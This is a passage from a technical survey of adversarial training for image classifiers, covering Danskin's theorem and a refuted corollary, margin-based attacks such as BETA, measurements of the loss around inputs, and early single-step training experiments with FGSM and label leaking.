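The loss that an attack finds, a(θ), is therefore only a lower bound on the true maximum, φ(θ):

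$$\varphi(\theta) = a(\theta) + \text{gap}(\theta), \qquad \text{gap}(\theta) \ge 0$$

In the three-class example, the gap for FGSM is 1.16 − 0.97 = 0.19. On a deep network, no number of failed attacks proves that the gap is zero.

Training lowers a(θ), but its effect on φ depends on how the gap changes. If an update lowers a(θ) by 0.3 and widens the gap by 0.5, the worst-case loss rises by 0.2 even though the logged training loss falls. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on PGD examples fall steadily during training and took this as a sign that they were solving the min-max problem. Their curve shows a(θ), measured with the same attack that produced the training examples. It is consistent with their conclusion, but the evidence for that conclusion has to come from attacks that training did not use.

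### Danskin's theorem and a false corollary

Lowering φ(θ) requires knowing how φ changes with the parameters. The worst perturbation also depends on θ, but a theorem that John Danskin proved in the 1960s shows that this dependence can often be ignored in the calculation.

The theorem needs a closed and bounded set of permitted perturbations, which the box is. It also needs a loss that is differentiable in θ, with a gradient that varies continuously in both θ and δ. Let S*(θ) be the set of all perturbations that attain the maximum. When θ moves in a direction h, the rate at which φ changes is

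$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} \; h \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

If only one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of the loss at x + δ* with δ* held fixed. This is because the loss is flat in δ at a maximiser inside the box, so a slight shift in its position barely changes the loss, while a maximiser on the boundary usually stays there. This result justifies treating δ as a constant in the parameter update.

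Mądry and colleagues' corollary also covers the case of several maximisers. They claim that, for any one of them, if the parameter gradient there is not zero, a small enough step against it lowers φ. If that were true, one exact maximiser per image would always be enough. Their proof sets h equal to the gradient at the chosen maximiser. The maximum in Danskin's formula is then at least h·h, which is positive, so φ rises along h. They conclude that φ must fall along −h.

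That conclusion doesn't follow. For a smooth function, the rate of change along −h is minus the rate along h, but φ is the highest of several functions and can have a kink where it rises in both directions. Putting −h into Danskin's formula gives

$$\varphi'(\theta; -h) = -\min_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} \; h \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

This is negative only if the gradient at every maximiser has a positive inner product with h. One maximiser can't settle the matter.

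*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) identified the error and gave a counterexample in which the step raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate. Lecture slides by one of the coauthors, *Mathematics of Data* (Cevher, 2023), give a very short counterexample. Let φ(θ) be the maximum of θδ for δ between −1 and 1, so φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, and a step against it to θ = −0.1 raises φ from 0 to 0.1.

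This refutes the corollary, but θ = 0 is already the best point in this example, so no step would have helped. With two parameters, the corollary can fail even at a point where some step would help. Suppose an image has two harmful perturbations, with losses g₁·θ and g₂·θ, where g₁ = (1, 1) and g₂ = (−2, 1). At θ = (0, 0) both losses are zero, so both perturbations are maximisers.

| Step from (0, 0) | Loss at perturbation 1 | Loss at perturbation 2 | Worst case |
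|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 g₁ = (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| −0.1 g₂ = (0.2, −0.1) | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| (0, −0.1) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Training on either perturbation alone increases the worst-case loss, although there is a direction that reduces the loss on both. Smaller steps don't help, because a step of −t·g₁ always gives a worst-case loss of t.

Exact ties like this are rare, but near ties cause almost the same problem. At θ = (0.001, 0) the first perturbation is the only maximiser, so the step against g₁ is a descent direction. But it lowers the worst case only if the step is shorter than 0.003 g₁. A step of 0.1 g₁ raises the worst case from 0.001 to 0.098. Training also tends to create near ties, because lowering the highest of several losses reduces the maximum only until another loss becomes the highest. In a later seminar talk, *Adversarial training should be cast as a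 non-zero sum game*, Cevher shows measurements consistent with this, in which perturbations of one image that started from different random points stayed well apart but reached similar losses.

### A corrected direction, and why training works without it

Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which collects several strong perturbations, computes the parameter gradient at each, and looks for the weighted average of these gradients that gives the steepest descent. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts DDi to language tasks, explains that DDi uses a finite set of perturbations in place of the possibly infinite set of maximisers. In the two-parameter example, weighting g₁ by α and g₂ by 1 − α gives the average (3α − 2, 1). This vector is shortest at α = 2/3, where it equals (0, 1), and a step against it is the good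 step in the table.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports that DDi raised robustness faster than PGD early in training, and more stably, on networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a common layer that rescales activations using the statistics of the current batch). PGD still did better on the usual kind of network, which has both ReLU units and batch normalisation. Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that current theory can't explain this. Cevher tells students that the lack of a descent direction doesn't seem to matter in practice.

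The example above suggests one reason. Suppose training starts at (0, 0) and each step goes against the gradient of the currently worst perturbation, scaled by 0.1. The first step, against g₁, raises the worst case to 0.1. The second perturbation is now worse, so the next step goes against g₂ and lowers the worst case to −0.1. The third step goes against g₁ again and lowers it to −0.3. The parameters are then (0, −0.3), where three good steps of (0, −0.1) would have taken them. By switching between the perturbations, the attack does over several steps the averaging that DDi does in one.

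For linear models, the worst-case loss is convex in the parameters, so the gradient at any exact maximiser is a subgradient, a generalised slope. Descent along subgradients with shrinking steps reaches the minimum, even though single steps may raise the loss. This guarantee doesn't carry over to deep networks, because their loss isn't convex in the parameters. Still, it helps explain why PGD works in practice, and why the extra attacks that DDi needs for every image may not be worth the computation.

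A more serious gap between the theorem and practice is that PGD may not find a maximiser. Maini and colleagues note that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply for this reason, although training works well in experiments. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this too, and add that ReLU networks are not differentiable everywhere. They dismiss the ReLU problem because the non-differentiable points have measure zero, so training should never land on one. For local maxima, they consider a smaller region of the box in which the perturbation that PGD found has the highest loss. If no other point in that region has equally high loss, Danskin's theorem holds there and the update makes progress against that perturbation, though it may not help against a higher maximum elsewhere in the box.

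*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a generalised form of Danskin's theorem that allows non-smooth losses, so ReLU units are not an obstacle in principle. The theorem still requires at least one optimal perturbation, and a suboptimal one can give a zero gradient and halt training. With the function θδ, for example, an attack that returns δ = 0 gives a zero gradient at every θ, so θ never changes, even when |θ| is large and could easily be reduced. The quality of the inner maximiser therefore matters more to the argument than the faulty corollary does.

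### Cross-entropy and the count of errors

The attacks so far maximise cross-entropy, but the attacker wants a wrong label. Robey and colleagues argue that these are different goals and that standard adversarial training suffers from confusing them. Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy because it is, up to a constant factor, an upper bound on the number of errors, so lowering it also limits the errors. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy has no such guarantee, because raising an upper bound doesn't force the quantity it bounds to rise.

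An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can choose a perturbation that causes no error over one that does. Suppose a classifier has ten classes and there are two permitted perturbations. Under the first, the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.11 and each of the other nine just under 0.10, so it is very unsure but correct, and the cross-entropy loss is 2.21. Under the second, it gives the true class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, so it is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71.

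The room for such a mistake depends on the number of classes, K. A loss below ln 2 (0.69) guarantees a correct answer. A loss above ln K means that the true class has a probability below 1/K, so some other class must have a higher one. Between these values, the loss alone doesn't determine whether the answer is right. With two classes the limits coincide, so the problem doesn't arise. With ten classes the uncertain range runs from 0.69 to 2.30, and with the thousand classes of ImageNet it runs up to 6.91.

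Robey and colleagues also show that the problem can arise with a simple linear model and a perfect optimiser. They use the three-class classifier from above but limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 0.8. The highest cross-entropy in that disc is 0.97, at the point (0, −0.2), where the classifier is still correct. The classifier is wrong at (0.57, −0.43), which is also in the disc, but the cross-entropy there is only 0.92. The example depends on the shape of the budget, because in the L-infinity box of the same radius the cross-entropy is highest at the corners, where it reaches 1.16 and the classifier is wrong.

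They conclude that using cross-entropy on both sides of the min-max problem "voids all guarantees" about robustness. This is right about attacks, since a model that survives the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy may still fail at another, but it goes too far about training. An image with a loss below ln 2 is always classified correctly, so any image that a permitted perturbation can turn into an error has a worst-case loss of at least ln 2. The worst-case cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case count of errors, and lowering it is a legitimate way to limit those errors.

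The argument does show that the bound can be very loose. With the two ten-class outputs above, the true worst-case count is 1, while the bound from the highest cross-entropy is 3.2. The loss at the perturbation that causes the error gives a bound of 1.03. Both bounds require an exact inner maximum, which no attack on a deep network is guaranteed to find. A bound also does not establish whether the parameters that minimise it are the ones with the fewest errors, a property theorists call calibration. Robey and colleagues report that two papers claimed no convex loss has this property for linear models under attack, and that a third disputed the claim.

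### BETA: one search for each wrong class

Robey and colleagues have the attacker maximize a margin instead of cross-entropy. The margin for a wrong class j is the score of class j minus the score of the true class, so it is positive when the classifier scores the wrong class higher. If the largest margin over all wrong classes and permitted perturbations is positive, the perturbation that attains it causes an error, and if it is negative, no permitted perturbation can cause one. The maximum of cross-entropy does not provide this exact test.

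Their attack, BETA (short for "best targeted attack"), runs a separate search for every wrong class:

1. For each wrong class, start from a perturbation in the box.
2. Take repeated gradient steps that raise the margin of that class, projecting back onto the box and the valid pixel range after each.
3. Compare the final margins and return the perturbation with the largest one.

In the three-class example with the Euclidean budget, the searches for classes 2 and 3 each find a point where the classifier is wrong. On a deep network, each search can still end at a local maximum, so BETA removes the mismatch between the losses, but its attack can still fall short of the true worst case.

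During training, the defender minimises cross-entropy at the perturbation that BETA returns. The attacker and defender have different objectives, hence the "non-zero-sum game" in the paper's title. With ten classes and ten steps, BETA needs 90 forward-backward passes for the attack and one for the parameter update, while PGD-10 needs 11 in total. On ImageNet, BETA would need a search for each of the 999 wrong classes.

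Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with five attacks: FGSM, PGD with 10 and 40 steps, ten-step BETA, and APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size. They tested both the last checkpoint and the best one, chosen on held-out data. Each robust accuracy below is the lowest across the five attacks.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
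|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.0% | 41.4% | 41.0% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA beats PGD by 0.7 points in robust accuracy and 1.7 points in clean accuracy, which are small gains for about eight times the computation. MART, a modified form of PGD training in the same comparison, reaches 44.8% robust accuracy with ten steps, which is higher than ten-step BETA. BETA's lead over PGD is larger at the last checkpoint, at 4.6 points, because the PGD model undergoes robust overfitting, a late decline in robust test accuracy, and the BETA models mostly don't.

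Robey and colleagues infer that robust overfitting results from using the wrong loss for the attacker. Their experiment alone can't establish this, because BETA also replaces one search per image with nine. Some decline also remains with BETA. Under the ten-step BETA attack, the accuracy of the model trained with 20-step BETA falls from 46.9% at its best checkpoint to 45.9% at its last.

### How often the mismatch matters

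The same experiments give a rough idea of how many errors an attacker misses by maximising cross-entropy. On the best checkpoint of the PGD-trained network, accuracy was 45.9% under 40-step PGD and 43.6% under ten-step BETA. On networks trained with MART and with TRADES, another modification of PGD training, BETA lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points more than PGD did. In these comparisons, PGD missed errors on roughly two to four CIFAR-10 images in a hundred. On the last checkpoint of the PGD-trained network, however, accuracy was lower under PGD (39.5%) than under BETA (40.2%).

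Part of BETA's advantage must come from its nine searches. Mądry and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the loss by running PGD with the margin-based loss from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46.8% accuracy against 30 steps with that loss and 45.8% against 20 steps with cross-entropy. On MNIST, with 40 steps each, the figures were 94.0% and 93.2%. A single search with a margin loss was therefore slightly weaker than one with cross-entropy. BETA's benefit seems to come mainly from targeting each wrong class separately, for which the margin is a natural objective.

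The mismatch therefore matters when measuring robustness, where a few points can change a ranking. On nine of the strongest published CIFAR-10 models, 30-step BETA gave accuracies within 0.2 points of AutoAttack in about a fifth of the time. The case for replacing cross-entropy in training is weaker, because the gains at the best checkpoint are small and the added computation is large.

Some theory also supports changing the attacker's loss. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora study two-layer networks and let the attacker maximise a lower bound on the count of errors, which they obtain by reflecting the usual loss about the origin. With two classes, let z be the score in favour of the correct class. The usual loss is ζ(−z) and the reflected one is −ζ(z). Both rise as z falls, so the worst perturbation is the same for both. But at z = 10 the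 usual loss is almost flat, while the reflected loss has a slope of almost −1. The change therefore helps an attack that steps along the raw gradient but makes no difference to one that uses sign steps, which ignore the gradient's size.

Mianjy and Arora prove that the inner PGD attack converges with the reflected loss. They also bound the number of iterations that adversarial training as a whole needs, for any network width and any initial parameters. This bound assumes linearly separable data, which a linear classifier could already classify correctly. On a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the worst case in one step.

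## Measurements of the loss around an input

No theorem gives the gap between the loss that PGD finds on a deep network and the true maximum in the box, so researchers have measured the loss around individual images. The claim that access to gradients gives consistent adversarial examples can mean that the attack raises the loss on nearly every image, or that runs from different starting points reach similar losses on the same image. Neither implies the other; on the sine curve used earlier, for example, iterative FGSM raises the loss, but PGD from random starts ends at two very different values.

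### Gradient directions and random directions

FGSM raises the loss on most images if the network has had only ordinary training. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues measured an error rate of 99.9% on a shallow softmax classifier and 89.4% on a maxout network, a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong predictions was 97.6%.

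A possible explanation is that any change of this size would do the same damage. If so, training on random noise of the same size should protect a network about as well as training on FGSM examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two maxout networks on noise as controls:

| Training inputs | Error rate on FGSM examples |
|---|---|
| Clean images only | 89.4% |
| Each pixel raised or lowered by ε at random | 86.2% |
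| Uniform noise between −ε and ε on each pixel | 90.4% |
| Clean images and FGSM examples | 17.9% |

The control that moves every pixel by exactly ε is the more informative one because FGSM changes each pixel by the same amount, so the two differ only in which corner of the box they move the input to. Training with noise made almost no difference, and the differences of a few points between the first three rows may be due to chance.

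Goodfellow and colleagues explain this result using the dot product of the perturbation and the input gradient g, which approximates the change in the loss. For a random corner of the box, the terms mostly cancel, so the dot product has an expected value of zero and a typical size of ε‖g‖₂. For FGSM, it is ε‖g‖₁. If the components of g follow a bell curve, the FGSM value is about 22 times the typical random one on MNIST and about 44 times on CIFAR-10. The advantage is smaller when few pixels matter, but random search still does badly. If only 25 pixels mattered, a random corner would match FGSM on all of them about once in 34 million tries.

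About half of all random corners lower the loss, so training on noise mostly gives a network inputs that are no harder than clean ones. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as a search for the hardest noisy examples.

### A hundred thousand starts per image

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD reaches similar losses from different starting points. They took five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, and ran PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points in the box around each image until the loss stopped rising. They did this on a normally trained network and an adversarially trained one for each dataset. The final losses for each image and network formed a narrow cluster without outliers, and they were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

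PGD consistently reached similar losses, but the perturbations it found were far apart. The distance between two of them was close to the expected distance between two random points in the box, which is about 1.4 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, or roughly four-fifths of the distance from the clean image to a corner. The angles between them were close to 90°, as expected for unrelated directions in so many dimensions. Some had a negative dot product with the gradient at the clean image, so the linear approximation would predict that they lower the loss.

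Distances and angles give every pixel the same weight, so they may exaggerate how different two attacks are. Two corner perturbations that agree on a tenth of the pixels and are unrelated on the rest form an angle of 84°, but the shared tenth might cause most of the increase in loss. However, Mądry and colleagues measured the loss along the straight line between two maxima and found that it dipped in the middle, although it stayed well above the loss at a random point. If the pixels on which the two perturbations disagree had no effect, the loss would have stayed level. An image therefore seems to have many distinct worst cases of nearly equal loss. With such near ties, a parameter step that lowers the loss at one perturbation can raise it at another.

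From these results Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attack using only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find much higher maxima than PGD does. On this view PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, and a network that resists it will resist every other first-order attack. They argue that it is reasonable to consider only first-order attacks because nearly all optimisation in machine learning uses first-order methods, and they compare this restriction to the one in cryptography, which considers only attackers with limited computing time.

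They also saw a parallel with ordinary training, which many researchers believe works because the loss, as a function of the weights, has many minima of similar value. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) rejects this parallel. Training adjusts millions of weights, usually more than it needs to fit the data, and theorists link the similar minima to this surplus. An attack on a CIFAR-10 image can adjust only 3,072 numbers. The objection removes one reason to expect the clustering on other images and networks, but it doesn't contradict the measurements.

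### What restarts can and cannot establish

Ten images are too few to establish how often starts agree. On the whole MNIST test set, starts sometimes differ in whether the attack succeeds. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 91.8% accuracy against 100-step PGD from one start and 89.3% against the best of 20 starts, so about 250 of the 10,000 test images withstood one run but not all 20. If an image is close to the decision boundary, starts that reach similar losses can still lead to different classifications.

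Restarts make less difference on newer networks. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models from RobustBench with up to 500 steps of ε/4 per image. They found that PGD with a fixed step size often ends in a cycle, jumping between the same few points on the edge of the box. On four of the models, half of the images that withstood the attack reached a cycle within about 40 steps. They then restarted PGD from a new random point whenever it entered a cycle, which gave these images about a dozen starts each. The extra starts lowered robust accuracy by only about 0.3 points on each of the four models. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that, on vision transformers, three random starts raised the attack's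 success rate but did not change how the types of model compared.

PGD runs from different starting points can agree without having found the maximum loss. In Doldo and colleagues' experiments, accuracy under PGD differed from accuracy under AutoAttack by up to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 7 on CIFAR-100, far more than restarting PGD changed it.

One reason is that all the runs maximize the same loss. In the earlier three-class example with a Euclidean budget, cross-entropy has a single peak, so PGD with small enough steps reaches it from every start. Even a hundred thousand restarts would all end there and miss the errors elsewhere in the disc. For linear models, *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) proves that a separate search for each wrong class always finds an optimal attack if the permitted set is convex. Restarts on cross-entropy, or on a margin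 loss that doesn't fix the wrong class in advance, have no such guarantee.

Restarts also cannot rule out rare maxima, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. If none of 100,000 random starts reaches a higher maximum, we can be 95% confident that less than 0.003% of the box consists of starting points that lead to one. This is a weak limit in high dimensions. Suppose PGD finds the higher maximum only if 20 particular pixels each start in the correct half of their range. The suitable starting points then fill about a millionth of the box, and 100,000 random starts have about a 90% chance of missing them entirely.

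For small networks, an exact solver can determine whether PGD has missed an adversarial example. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) describes a ReLU network by linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for each unit that could be active at some points in the box and inactive at others. Given enough time, the solver finds a permitted perturbation that causes an error or proves that there is none.

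They applied it to a PGD-trained MNIST network with 400 hidden units and a budget of 0.1. The network misclassified 4.02% of clean test images. PGD raised the error rate to 9.03%, but the true worst case was 9.74%, so PGD missed about one in eight of the correctly classified images that an attacker could make the network misclassify. The gap was much larger on a network trained to minimize a provable upper bound on the loss with a budget of 0.4. PGD raised its error rate from 26.13% to 39.22%, but the true worst case was 48.98%, so PGD missed more than four in ten such images.

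Tjeng and colleagues explain that PGD finds an adversarial example only if it starts in that example's basin of attraction, the region from which gradient steps lead to it. They found that the success rate drops sharply when the smallest harmful perturbation is almost as large as the budget, probably because the basins are then small. They point out that training could therefore make a network look robust when it isn't, by pushing many adversarial examples to the edge of the box without removing them.

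*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) plots the loss around an MNIST image of an eight for which PGD missed an adversarial example. With 200 steps and ten restarts, PGD found only points that the network still classified as an eight. An exact solver found a point within the same perturbation limit that the network classified as a two. The plot suggests that the gradients in this region didn't point towards the worst case.

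*Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (2019) challenges the first-order conjecture more directly. It repeats the measurement with 100,000 starts on adversarially trained MNIST networks, but guides the gradient attack with bounds on the network's outputs over whole regions of the box. It reports an average relative improvement of 47% over PGD and concludes that PGD is not the ultimate first-order adversary. Strictly, the conjecture covers only attacks that rely on gradients alone, and this attack also uses the bounds. But the result undermines the broader hope that resistance to PGD would carry over to all practical attacks. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) also undermines that hope, because its gradient-free attack found errors that PGD had missed.

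### How linear the loss is

Another approach is to measure how well the gradient at the clean image predicts the loss in the rest of the box. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define the local linearity measure as the largest error of the linear approximation:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left| L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - L(\theta, x, y) - \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y) \right|$$

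A small γ limits how much any attack can improve on FGSM. FGSM picks the point in the box where the linear approximation is highest. The real loss there is at most γ below the approximation's maximum, and the highest real loss anywhere in the box is at most γ above it, so FGSM comes within 2γ of the worst case.

Qin and colleagues trained five wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and measured γ on the training images. They measured robust accuracy with an attack that targets each wrong class separately.

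| PGD steps in training | Order of magnitude of γ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

As the number of steps increased from two to four, γ fell by a factor of about a hundred and robust accuracy rose from zero to nearly its final level. Further steps changed neither much. A γ of 0.1 means that FGSM comes within 0.2 of the highest loss in the box, whereas a γ of 10 gives no useful limit. Qin and colleagues could only search for the largest error, using 50 gradient steps, so the true γ may be higher.

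Qin and colleagues tested whether curvature caused the failures, which the table alone doesn't establish, by training networks with a penalty on γ in place of the adversarial loss. Such a network reached 44.5% robust accuracy when training used two gradient steps to find the largest error of the linear approximation, while two-step adversarial training gave zero. This is much stronger evidence than the table that keeping the loss nearly linear prevents the failure.

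Near-linearity would also explain why different starts reach similar losses, since on an exactly linear loss they would all end at the same corner. But near-linearity seems to conflict with the large distances Mądry and colleagues found between the maxima. These distances probably arise because gradient components close to zero can change sign within the box, so two runs may push the same pixel in opposite directions. This moves the perturbations far apart but hardly changes the loss.

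The same pattern holds for larger images. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measures something similar on 10,000 ImageNet images, the squared error from linearly interpolating the loss between two random points in the box. This error was about a hundred times smaller in two robustly trained models than in an ordinary one, and lowest after adversarial training. Because the error is squared, the loss was only about ten times closer to linear. Random points are a weaker test than Qin and colleagues' search because they rarely lie in harmful directions.

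In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) perturbed each of 100 ImageNet images 50 times with FGSM from random starts and followed each image's cloud of perturbed points through the layers of a ResNet-50. The cloud grew wider from layer to layer in an ordinary network but kept roughly the same width in an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network evidently keeps the effects of many different perturbations small at once.

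Even so, a smooth loss in one box doesn't guarantee robustness in a larger one. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained two small networks with PGD, one with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images. Under a 20-step attack with a budget of 0.1, their average losses levelled off at similar values, 0.39 and 0.44. Their accuracies at that budget were also similar, 73.0% and 75.3%. At a budget of 0.2, the network trained on the smaller budget had only 8.4% accuracy, while the other had 68.2%. Durgule concludes that loss curves don't reliably indicate robustness, but this compares losses at a budget of 0.1 with accuracies at 0.2.

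Durgule's gradient measurements are harder to explain. At the first step of the attack, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.76 on the network trained with the smaller budget and only 0.20 on the one trained with the larger budget, although the second network was more robust at both budgets. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the gradients, so where the loss is nearly flat, the gradients can change direction sharply with little effect on the loss.

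## Training experiments with single-step attacks

FGSM finds a near-worst-case perturbation only where the loss is nearly linear, and training on FGSM examples can itself make the loss less linear. Researchers took about three years to discover this. Most of the early experiments, from 2014 to 2017, used single-step attacks because slower attacks required too much compute, and the results looked very good at first.

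### A regulariser for handwritten digits

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of the clean loss and the loss on FGSM examples:

$$\tilde{L}(\theta, x, y) = \alpha L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L\big(\theta,\; x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big)$$

They set α to 0.5, which worked well enough that they tried no other value. This training cut a maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also lowered the error on clean test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, a difference of ten images in a test set of 10,000.

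The benefit was clearer in a larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240. Ordinary training overfitted and gave a test error of 1.14%, while five adversarially trained copies averaged 0.78%. This was the best published result for models without information about which pixels are neighbours, although it was statistically indistinguishable from another method's 0.79%.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that adversarial training is an effective regulariser, meaning that it reduces overfitting. They also took the success of an attack that takes so little computation as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this explanation. It traces where a network switches from one linear map to another along a line, and finds many more switches in the FGSM direction than in random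 ones. It concludes that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false. This conclusion is too strong, because the number of switches doesn't show how much the slope changes at each one, and a loss can rise steadily through many slightly different linear pieces.

Two of the 2014 results now look like early warnings. The adversarially trained network had an error rate of 19.6% on FGSM examples computed on an ordinary network, but 17.9% on examples computed on the trained network itself. A white-box attack should do at least as well as a transferred one, though the 1.7-point gap is easy to overlook.

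The other warning came from experiments that perturbed hidden-layer activations instead of pixels. When the activations were unbounded, training made them very large, so a perturbation of fixed size had little effect. The training loss fell because the attack had become weaker. Pixels have a fixed range, so training can't weaken an input attack by making the inputs larger, but it can weaken one in another way.

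Iterative FGSM didn't yet exist in 2014. In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) reported that a model trained on single-step examples usually resists new single-step examples, but that slower, iterative attacks usually fool it.

### One-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues scaled the method up to ImageNet and an Inception v3 network. Each of their 50 machines processed batches of 32 images and replaced 16 of them with perturbed versions. They found it important to keep clean and perturbed images in the same batch, because the network used batch normalisation. With m images in a batch, of which k are perturbed, the loss was

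$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\left(\sum_{\text{clean}} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{\text{perturbed}} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)\right)$$

With λ = 0.3, the perturbed half of the batch carried 23% of the total weight, compared with 50% in the MNIST experiments. Replacing the whole batch with perturbed images lowered clean accuracy by another 1.3 points and hardly improved accuracy on perturbed images.

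Networks trained with a single budget ε became robust only to that value, so Kurakin and colleagues drew a new ε for each image, between 0 and 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, with small values more likely.

Their inner maximiser was a single sign step towards the label that the network considered least likely:

$$\delta = -\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big)$$

Here y_LL is the least likely label, and the minus sign makes the step lower its loss.

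The defence seemed almost complete against the attack used in training. At a budget of 16/255, accuracy on adversarial images was 29.5% after ordinary training and 73.9% after adversarial training, while clean accuracy fell only from 78.4% to 77.6%. Kurakin and colleagues attributed the small loss on clean images to a difference between datasets. Adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which helps on MNIST, where networks overfit, but ImageNet networks still make many errors on their training images, and a regulariser can increase those errors.

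Training with single-step attacks gave little or no protection against iterative attacks. When the attack repeated the step towards the least likely label many times, the adversarially trained network's accuracy at 16/255 was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for a network with ordinary training. Under iterative FGSM, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one, at 23.2% compared with 25.9%. Even at the small budget of 2/255, adversarial training raised accuracy under the iterated least-likely attack only from 23.3% to 29.1%.

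Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but this was slow, gave no robustness and significantly reduced clean accuracy. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary. Their budgets may also be part of the reason, since 16/255 is four times the budget now common on ImageNet. The result is therefore weak evidence against multi-step training in general.

Kurakin and colleagues still saw some practical value in one-step training, because iterative examples transferred badly. Among FGSM examples that fooled one Inception v3 network, 56% also fooled a second one trained from a different random start. For the iterated least-likely attack, only 13% did. They argued that an attacker without the network's parameters would therefore have to rely on one-step attacks, which the trained network appeared to resist. This argument assumes that a network that resists its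 own one-step examples also resists those from other networks, which they had not established.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues preferred the least likely label because training on FGSM had produced a network that was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. The network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 88.7% of images perturbed by FGSM with a budget of 8/255, so the perturbation corrected its prediction on at least 12% of the images.

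They call the cause label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation can reveal that label. In the logistic regression model for 3s and 7s, each digit has its own FGSM pattern. A linear model can't use these patterns to identify the digit, because each one always moves the score towards the wrong digit, but a deep network can learn to recognise them and predict the correct label from them.

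The test for label leaking compares two perturbed versions of the same image, one computed with the true label and one without it. The label has leaked if the network classifies the first correctly and the second wrongly. Kurakin and colleagues found no leaking with iterative attacks, presumably because these attacks produce perturbations that are more varied and harder to recognise.

The remedy is to use an attack that never sees the true label. For testing, they recommend replacing it with the label that the network itself predicts. On an image that the network gets wrong, the perturbation then contains no hint of the right answer. But the predicted label was a poor choice for training. The comparison below shows accuracy after a shorter training run, with FGSM as the test attack:

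| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on FGSM examples, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 36.7% |
| FGSM with the true label | 74.9% | 83.2% |
| FGSM with the predicted label | 76.4% | 40.0% |
| One step towards a random label | 76.4% | 72.5% |
| One step towards the least likely label | 76.3% | 72.2% |
| Random change of ±ε to each pixel | 76.5% | 32.7% |

Label leaking inflates the 83.2%, so Kurakin and colleagues recommended stepping towards a random label or the least likely one. They also rechecked the MNIST network from 2014 and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, so leaking had little effect on the earlier results. Leaking also doesn't explain the failure against iterative attacks, since the network trained with steps towards the least likely label failed without it.

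### Two ways to reach a low training loss

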